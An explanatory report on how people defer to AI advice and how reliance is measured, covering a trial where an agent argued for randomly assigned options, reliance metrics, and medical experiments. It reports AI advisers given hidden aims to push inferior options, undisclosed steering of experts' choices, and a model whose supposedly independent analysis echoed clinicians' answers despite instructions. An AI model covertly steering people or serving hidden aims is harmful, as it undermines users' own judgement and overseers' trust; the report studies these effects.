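Their answer holds for any measure that needs an ideal benchmark. They propose instead that people and machines explore the uncertainty together, but they haven't tested this. They also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. But an experimenter can measure a machine's influence without knowing the right answer, by randomly varying its recommendation and checking whether people's choices change with it.

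### A trial with the agent's leaning set by coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind, conducted at Anthropic, which makes the AI agent tested. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption at issue, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action has. Each spent about an hour with the agent, Claude Code, analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and its board had to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. To estimate the gain, each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation.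 Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms and compare their levels | Compare how much farms changed over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
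| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from the analysts told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, analysts followed the agent's leaning 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it half the time. This means the coin flip changed the probability that an analyst would choose a given option by 72 percentage points.

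*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German trade article (Cornelißen, 2026), reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other one. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. If so, teaching these analysts to trust the agent less might have changed little, though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

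The agent had this influence without deceiving anyone. On 77 per cent of the decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. The analysts seldom pressed it, and on 39 per cent of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. A board reading those answers would have had little idea how much of the reasoning came from the agent. The omission was not necessarily dishonest, since whether an argument is sound doesn't depend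 on who thought of it.

### The recommendation, the errors and the limits

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much weaker effect, 17 points. If the agent's leaning had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent cutoff. The leaning also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this too could have been chance.

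The four earlier leanings mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This is probably because the four choices largely determined the estimate, and the recommendation depended on whether the estimate reached the board's 3 to 4 per cent. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation therefore sees the step where the agent had the least direct influence.

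The agent may also have prevented many plain mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips determined only which way the agent leaned, so they do not prove that the agent caused these differences. Even so, a manager who withdrew the agent because of the 86 per cent figure might get more independent choices but also far more seriously flawed analyses.

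Delegating more work to a machine does not guarantee fewer errors either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test.

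The trial is a limited guide to ordinary offices. The researchers told the agent to take sides. They used only one task, with synthetic data, and no real cooperative stood to lose anything. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

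The 86 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often experts follow an agent in normal use. But the agent has leanings even without hidden instructions. In a separate check, an agent not told to take sides chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. That check doesn't show how hard it would press those options on a person.

### Whether following the agent was a mistake

None of the choices was an error on its own, because the researchers had picked options that a competent analyst could defend. An analyst with no view of her own and an hour to spend loses little by accepting reasonable advice. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) summarises an essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss, who similarly argues that deferring to an AI can lead people to better assumptions or help them catch errors they would have missed. A good argument is also a proper reason to change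 one's mind, and the trial cannot distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along.

But the agent's preference was not evidence that either option was better, even if its arguments were good. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued just as honestly for the opposite option. An analyst who treated its preference as evidence was mistaken, though she had no way of knowing. This criticism is weaker outside the trial, where an agent's preference is not random and may reflect wide knowledge of statistics.

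Knowledge of statistics does not settle all of the choices, though. Counting every farm equally measures what the service does for a typical member, while weighting farms by production measures what it does for the total harvest. If the service helps small farms and does nothing for large ones, the first method could show a gain of 5 per cent, above the board's requirement, and the second a gain of 1 per cent, below it. The cooperative has to decide which measure matters. An analyst who picked either weighting without telling the board about the choice made a decision that belonged to the board, and this would be true even if she had never consulted an agent.

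Asking operators whether the advice helped them will not reveal such problems and can't replace a known answer, because people may not notice when an adviser steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some options were worse by design, so following the adviser could be a mistake. The 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer one by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral one.

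### Designing for responsiveness and resilience

John Lee co-wrote the standard definition of trust in automation. He and Erin Chiou later argued, in *Trusting Automation*, a review first published in 2021, that designers should support trusting as a process that continues for as long as a person and a machine work together. They consider this a better goal than maximising trust or even calibrating it. Like the National Academies committee, they want more attention to how the person can influence the machine.

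*Responsiveness* (Chiou and Lee write "responsivity") is the machine's ability to adjust to the person's goals and circumstances. *Resilience* is the whole arrangement's ability to cope when goals conflict or something unexpected happens. Chiou and Lee expect both to matter more than reliability and reliance as machines become more capable. Their model covers the situation the person and machine face, how each interprets the other's signals, how one exchange affects the next and what strategies develop over time.

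A design aimed only at calibrated trust would show the hospital's managers how well the planning system had performed and let them accept or refuse its recommendation. In a responsive design, a manager could tell the system that two experienced nurses were about to leave the emergency department, and the system would revise its recommendation and show what had changed. For resilience, the hospital could set a date to review the decision and keep the new nurse free to move.

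The proposal suits judgement calls because neither quality depends on a known answer. But it is a conceptual model and doesn't give buyers a score they can demand from suppliers. An overly responsive system, which adjusts to everything a manager tells it, may also end up agreeing with her and be unable to help her find the flaws in her view. In the Anthropic trial, the analysts could have asked the agent at any time for the case against its own preference, but they often didn't. A machine that gives that case only when asked may therefore never give it.

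### What to require instead

On judgement calls, an organisation can set requirements for how its staff reach a decision, but not a target for how often they should follow a machine. It can check its records to see whether staff met the requirements. There is less evidence that such requirements work than that people defer to machines.

The operator can write down her own view, with a reason, before she sees the recommendation. This is meant to limit anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Experience gives little protection against anchoring. In a study described in The Transmitter, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience followed listing prices that researchers had manipulated as much as students did. Unlike the students, who admitted following the prices,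 the agents largely denied it.

Researchers have tested the effect of answering before seeing the machine's recommendation mainly in tasks with known answers. The Anthropic trial did not test it, but its results suggest the benefit may be modest, since analysts who already had a view still gave it up 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. Writing the view down first would at least leave a record of each change and the reason for it.

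The machine can also present the best case for each option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest this, but their trial shows only what happened when an agent argued for one side. An agent that favours one option might make a weak case for another, so the organisation should ask someone who prefers the other option whether the case for it is fair.

In data analysis, the machine can also calculate the alternatives. The cooperative's four two-way choices give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can easily run them all, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If 15 of the 16 show a gain above the board's requirement, the choices hardly matter, but if only eight do, the board needs to know before it votes. Before he puts his name to an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how other choices would change the conclusions. He suggests giving the agent standing instructions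 to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

A reader must also be able to trace each reason to its source. The organisation should not depend on people's own accounts for this, because so few analysts mentioned the agent. Cornelißen recommends recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, stresses knowing which methods an agent used, which files it opened and whether its results can be reproduced. The interviews are evidence that scientists want traceable reasons, but not that such reasons lead to better decisions. At a workshop, Heil watched staff check that an AI's answer had sources without checking whether those sources were up to date. Someone therefore has to open a sample of the sources and compare them with the report.

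Finally, an organisation can seek variety among its reviewers. Foss warns that several people can approve a decision without evaluating it independently. Suppose three departments each let the same agent choose the approach, and it picks its usual five options 91 per cent of the time. All three will then use the same approach about 75 per cent of the time, and their agreement will be almost no evidence of whether another approach would have led to a different decision.

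Using agents from different companies may help, but the evidence is weak. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh et al. (2026) ran two coding agents on the same social science study. One fitted an average of about 55 statistical models per run and the other about 18, so they worked differently. When the researchers introduced a bias, the changes in the two agents' choices were uncorrelated across 193 decisions. This could mean that a bias affects different agents differently, but it could also be noise, because none of the overall differences between the biased and ordinary runs was statistically clear. A surer way to get a separate opinion is to give one reviewer the data and the question but withhold the agent's analysis until she has chosen her own approach.

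These requirements take time, and few offices could apply them to every choice an agent makes in a day. Cornelißen reports that the trial researchers advise teams to decide which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for those. The 16 analyses can help teams choose them. If changing the weighting reverses the recommendation while changing the method of comparison barely affects the estimate, the board should spend its time on the weighting.

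## Measuring how far operators trust and rely on the machine

An organisation can measure whether its staff rely on a machine too much or too little when it can find out the right answers, as a hospital eventually can for most fractures. The easiest figures to collect are how much staff say they trust the machine and how often they agree with it. But a hospital could score well on both even if its doctors accepted every mistake the machine made.

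### Trust questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires. It has twelve statements about a system, which the operator rates from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven are favourable, for example that it is reliable. Evaluators often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

The average score cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows what score a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time should get. To check calibration, an evaluator should also ask operators how often they think the machine is right in each kind of case, and compare their answers with its record.

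Trust ratings are also a weak guide to what operators do. Patton and Wickens, in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance did. A trust survey after an upgrade could therefore lead managers to overestimate how much their staff's behaviour has changed.

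*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people with above-average ratings would also follow the advice more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings, so a high rating may partly reflect a lack of checking.

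### Whether trust is precise enough for engineering

The engineer Matthew Bolton argues in *Trust Is Not a Virtue* that trust is too imprecise to serve as an engineering measure. The trust questionnaire averages ratings of a system's integrity with ratings of its dependability, so two nurses can reach the same score for unrelated reasons. Suppose a hospital requires an average of 5.5 and its new alarm gets 4.8. The engineers cannot tell from the shortfall whether to change the alarm, the screen or the training. If the alarm is poor, the nurses may already trust it too much at 4.8.

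A rough measure of trust can still be useful if it predicts or helps explain something. Engineers routinely ask operators to rate their workload, which is no easier to define than trust. Trust ratings can also reveal a problem before it affects behaviour. Nurses who are losing patience with an alarm may answer it every time until someone switches it off, and a record of their responses would not show the problem beforehand. If their trust ratings fall after a software update, the hospital has a reason to ask what changed.

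This reply justifies using trust ratings to look for problems, but not to decide whether reliance is acceptable. For that, an evaluator has to observe what operators do and compare it with the right answers.

### Agreement and switching

The *agreement fraction* is the proportion of decisions in which the operator's final answer matches the machine's. It includes decisions where the operator would have given the same answer without the machine. The doctor in the earlier X-ray example agreed with the machine on 780 of 1,000 images without seeing its answers, so an agreement fraction of 78 per cent is possible without any reliance on the machine.

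The *switch fraction* excludes these coincidences. The operator judges each case alone, then sees the machine's recommendation and makes a final decision. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she adopted the machine's answer.

Neither figure depends on whether the person or the machine was right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a machine is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person follows seven of its recommendations. Her agreement fraction is 70 per cent whichever seven she follows. She gets all ten cases right if she follows the seven correct recommendations and rejects the other three, but only four right if she follows all three wrong ones and four of the correct ones.

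### Three ways of scoring the same decisions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of scoring reliance. The *traditional* view compares the operator's final decision with the recommendation and the right answer. The *appropriateness* view also uses the operator's first judgement, and counts only cases where either that judgement or the recommendation was right and the other was wrong. The *dominance* view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, labels every case by whether the machine's influence was helpful or harmful. Ten of the experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

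Suppose a doctor judges 400 X-rays for fractures, first alone and then with the machine's answer. Her first answer and the machine's are both right on 300 X-rays, only the machine's is right on 60, only hers is right on 20, and neither is right on 20. She keeps her answer whenever the machine's matches it. She switches to the machine's answer in 42 of the 60 cases where only it is right, and keeps her own in 12 of the 20 where only hers is right. The table gives the labels from the review, with the number of her cases in each row.

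| First judgement | Machine | Final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
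| Wrong | Right | Right | 42 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 300 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

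The views differ most over the 20 cases that the doctor and the machine both get wrong. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance, although the doctor would have made the same mistakes without the machine. The appropriateness view leaves them out because nobody can tell whether she relied on the machine or on herself. The labels also conflict when she correctly adopts the machine's answer. Under the dominance view this is "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two treat it as what she ought to do.

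Even evaluators who agree that over-reliance means accepting bad advice can report very different rates for this doctor:

| What the evaluator counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions that match the machine | 40 cases where the machine was wrong | 70% |
| Right first judgements she gave up | 20 cases where only she was right | 40% |
| Right first judgements she gave up | 80 cases where she first disagreed with the machine | 10% |
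| Right first judgements she gave up | All 400 cases | 2% |

All of these calculations are correct. The 70 per cent measures how often the machine's errors get past the doctor and reach patients, and the 40 per cent measures how often its advice leads her to abandon a right answer. But a supplier's promise of "less than 5 per cent over-reliance" would mean very little unless the supplier said what the percentage was of.

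### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and summarised it in two proportions. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the operator switches to the machine's answer when she was wrong at first and the machine was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right at first and the machine was wrong. The doctor's relative AI reliance is 42/60, or 70 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

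An evaluator needs to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because an operator who always follows the machine scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. An evaluator who had measured only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples without noticing the drop in self-reliance.

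A single score that combines good and bad reliance can improve even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that they had become better at distinguishing it from right advice.

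The doctor has some ability to tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. She switches to its answer in 70 per cent of the cases where only it is right, and in 40 per cent of those where only she is right. Even so, her review makes the results slightly worse. She rejects 18 right answers from the machine and keeps only 12 of her own, so she gets 354 cases right out of 400, when the machine alone would have got 360. When only one of them is right, it is the machine three times as often as the doctor, so a one-point change in relative AI reliance affects her total as much as a three-point change in relative self-reliance. With relative AI reliance at 70 per cent, she would need relative self-reliance of 90 per cent to match the machine.

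### How many cases a fair test needs

The doctor's 60 per cent is rough because it comes from only 20 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so when she is right she might stick to her answer less than half the time or nearly four times in five. The 70 per cent comes from 60 cases and has a narrower interval of about 57 to 80 per cent.

A better machine makes relative self-reliance harder to measure. A machine that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases makes about 20 errors in 2,000 ordinary cases. All 20 are usable only if the operator's first judgement is right in every one. If she is right in half of them, as the doctor was, it takes about 4,000 ordinary cases to get 20 usable ones. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side would take roughly 92 usable cases, which means at least 9,200 ordinary ones.

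A hospital can pool its doctors' cases to reach such numbers, but the result describes the group and may hide one doctor who accepts every recommendation. Evaluators can also plant errors in the test, as some organisations do for training. But if a tenth of the test cases contain errors, operators may become warier than they are at work, where one case in a hundred does.

The measures also require the operator's judgement before seeing the recommendation, which most workplaces do not record. Asking for it can change the result, because people may cling to an answer they have already given. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues chose to study people who see the recommendation from the start. That is closer to ordinary work, but it cannot separate the 8 right answers the doctor abandoned from the 20 mistakes she would have made anyway. A hospital could instead have some doctors judge cases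 without the machine and others judge the same cases with it. This would show how the machine changes the group's answers, but not which individual decisions it changed.

### Relying too little or on the wrong cases

An operator can lose accuracy by following the machine too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing the operator with an ideal reasoner who has the same information.

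On 80 of the X-rays, either the doctor's first judgement or the machine was right, but not both. Suppose 60 of these images were sharp, and the machine was right on 54 of them. The other 20 were blurred, and it was right on only 6. If sharpness is the only useful clue, an ideal reasoner would follow the machine on every sharp image and the doctor's first judgement on every blurred one, and get 54 + 14 = 68 right. The doctor got 42 + 12 = 54 right, 14 fewer.

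The doctor followed the machine 50 times, and the ideal reasoner would have followed it 60 times. Someone who also followed it 50 times, but chose those cases as well as the clue allows, would follow it on 50 of the sharp images and get about 45 of those right. She would keep the doctor's answer on the other 10 sharp images, getting about 1 right, and on the 20 blurred ones, getting 14 right. That makes 60 correct answers in total.

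The 14 lost answers therefore divide in two:

- *Reliance loss* is 68 − 60 = 8 answers, which the doctor lost by following the machine too seldom.
- *Discrimination loss* is 60 − 54 = 6 answers, which she lost by following it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that the operator and machine together could gain over the better of the two alone, which here is 68 − 60 = 8 answers. The results are 1.0 and 0.75.

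The doctor relied on the machine too little overall, but the relative measures make over-reliance look like the larger problem. She gave up 40 per cent of the answers that only she had right and refused only 30 per cent of those that only the machine had right. A warning to trust the machine less would probably have made her results worse. Telling her how often it is right could reduce the reliance loss, and telling her that it does badly on blurred images could reduce the discrimination loss.

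Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

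In the second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from their judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining the two. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the best rate, without helping them judge when to follow it.

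The difficult step is estimating what an ideal reasoner could have known. Almost every review or defendant is unique, so nobody can look up how often the AI is right on identical cases. The main analysis treats the outcomes in the data as if the ideal reasoner could have predicted them, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead. A hospital that uses the method should group its cases by features that a doctor can see, such as blur, and accept the less demanding benchmark that results.

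### Whether operators had enough information to do well

Calling a decision a mistake is unfair if the person had no way of knowing better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 experiments on AI advice. In 39 of them, there was a right answer and participants were uncertain about it, and all 39 were used to draw conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision.

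One of their examples is an imagined experiment about booking flights. Participants learn that an AI is 80 per cent accurate at predicting delays and see its confidence for each flight, but they do not learn how common delays are. The confidence figure is also ambiguous, because it may not take account of whether the AI has predicted a delay. Even a perfect reasoner could not calculate the chance of a delay from this information. If participants often follow wrong predictions, the researchers cannot tell whether the participants reasoned badly or made different guesses about the missing information.

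Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. In 25 of the 39 experiments, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. The same mismatch can occur in a hospital. On the ward in the earlier example, the nurse was right to answer all 140 alarms, even though 95 were false, because of the harm a miss could cause. An evaluator who counted every response to a false alarm as over-reliance would wrongly record 95 errors.

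Hullman and colleagues argue that a test that doesn't explain the odds to participants, even professionals who know their work, partly measures whether their beliefs happen to match the researchers' assumptions. They accept that a randomised comparison can still show that people did better with one display than with another. A hospital testing its own staff can avoid much of the problem by telling them how common the condition is and how much weight each kind of error carries, then scoring them by those weights.

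### Recommendations that are numbers or text

When a machine recommends a number, an operator can follow it partly. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 20 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees the machine's figure of 40 per cent and settles on 30, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the machine's figure, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the machine's figure and 1 if she adopts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which general practitioners moved 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

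The best weight depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the pathologist. If their errors are independent, equally large on average and not consistently too high or too low, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are instead typically twice as large as the machine's, a weight of 0.5 would be under-reliance. The best weight would be 0.8, because each estimate should be weighted in proportion to the inverse square of its typical error.

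The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the recommendation, and it can give results below 0 or above 1. One common alternative stays between 0 and 1, but only by ignoring the direction of the change. If the pathologist starts at 20, sees the machine recommend 40 and moves away from it to 10, her weight of advice is −0.5. The alternative gives 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation.

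Reliance on text is harder still to score, because a language model's answer can be partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason the usual methods fit such models badly. An evaluator could divide a report into claims and check which wrong ones the reader kept, but a reader who kept nine correct claims and one dangerous error would still score 90 per cent unless the evaluator weighted the claims by harm.

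### Pathologists under time pressure

Most of this research involves people who do not do the work for a living. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, and gave them a real AI model.

Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimates, which were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for others. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. Without the time limit, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the limit, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI.

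The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with the AI, the expert moved the estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Because the AI reduced the average error, a hospital that measured only that would have missed that these changes were wrong more often than right.

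Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies. This rate is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

This happened in 19 of the 280 assessments made with the time limit and 19 of the 280 made without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried, as their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on the measure that runs from 0 to 1. A ten-second countdown is an artificial kind of pressure, since pathologists are usually hurried by the number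 of samples waiting.

The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group judged the images twice without it. Experts often give different estimates for the same image on different days, so some of the 38 harmful changes might have happened anyway. A hospital that repeats the test could have some of its pathologists make both estimates unaided, then subtract their rate of harmful changes from the rate among those who used the AI.

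More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This could protect them from its errors or make them miss its good advice, and the reliance score alone doesn't show which. The finding suggests that results from crowd workers may not carry over to a department of senior pathologists, who would need their own test.

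## Choosing what operators see and when

Once an organisation knows which errors its operators make, changing the display is often the cheapest way to reduce them. Designers choose whether to show a recommendation, whether to show it before the operator has formed a view, and what explanation and confidence to attach. They also choose how much effort it takes to accept the recommendation and whether to label it as AI-generated. Most of these choices change how often people follow the machine, but few reliably help them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

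### Whether to show a recommendation at all

An operator who does not know the answer should often say so. A nurse can call a doctor, for example, and a radiologist can ask for another scan. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model supplying the advice was almost always wrong. The table gives results from the last two experiments.

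| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to make money by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People who saw the advice automatically still answered 79 per cent of the questions wrongly, which works out at an average loss of 6.5 cents per question. Without AI, the average loss was 0.7 cents.

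The incentives helped a little. People who could request advice did so for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with advice answered more accurately. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In an earlier experiment in the series, with no money at stake, participants rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as some "I don't know" responses. Following the advice was not necessarily foolish. Several leading models that the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right, and participants had little reason to suspect that this one would fail. If the advice had usually been right, fewer "I don't know" responses could have been an improvement, but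 Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested that.

One remedy is to withhold recommendations for the kinds of case on which the machine does worse than the operators. This is more direct than an "I don't know" button, which is unlikely to solve the problem because these participants already had that option. A hospital could withhold recommendations for the blurred X-rays in the earlier example. It would need separate accuracy figures for each kind of case, and it would still show recommendations for any kind on which it had not discovered the machine's weakness.

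### Before or after the operator's own judgement

If operators see the recommendation first, it may anchor their judgement. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested the effect of order in two experiments. In one, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed a range of skin diseases from 12 photographs. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images shown to each lay person and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 shown to each physician.

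In half of the design, people made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then decided again. In the other half, they saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a percentage point for lay people and two points for physicians, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The physicians' result is too imprecise to rule out a real difference of several points.

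*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, reports that the researchers nevertheless favour asking for the person's own diagnosis first. One reason is that more participants seemed to defer to the AI when they saw its output first. The increase was 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and 19 points among physicians who also saw a written explanation.

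That measure of deference is rough. Xu and colleagues counted someone as deferential if she got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong on only two of each lay person's images, so a person with poor judgement could easily get both wrong without deferring. The same problem affects their finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's output (65.8 per cent against 72.5).

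*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the two orders on 70 clinicians, who worked through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis and then compared it with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they answered first and then consulted it, and 85 per cent when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. When clinicians answered first, consulting the AI raised their scores on these decisions in about 36 per cent of cases and lowered them in 8 per cent.

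The order also affected the AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and its analysis, which was meant to be independent, tended to follow theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. Instructions to disregard the clinician's answer did not always prevent this.

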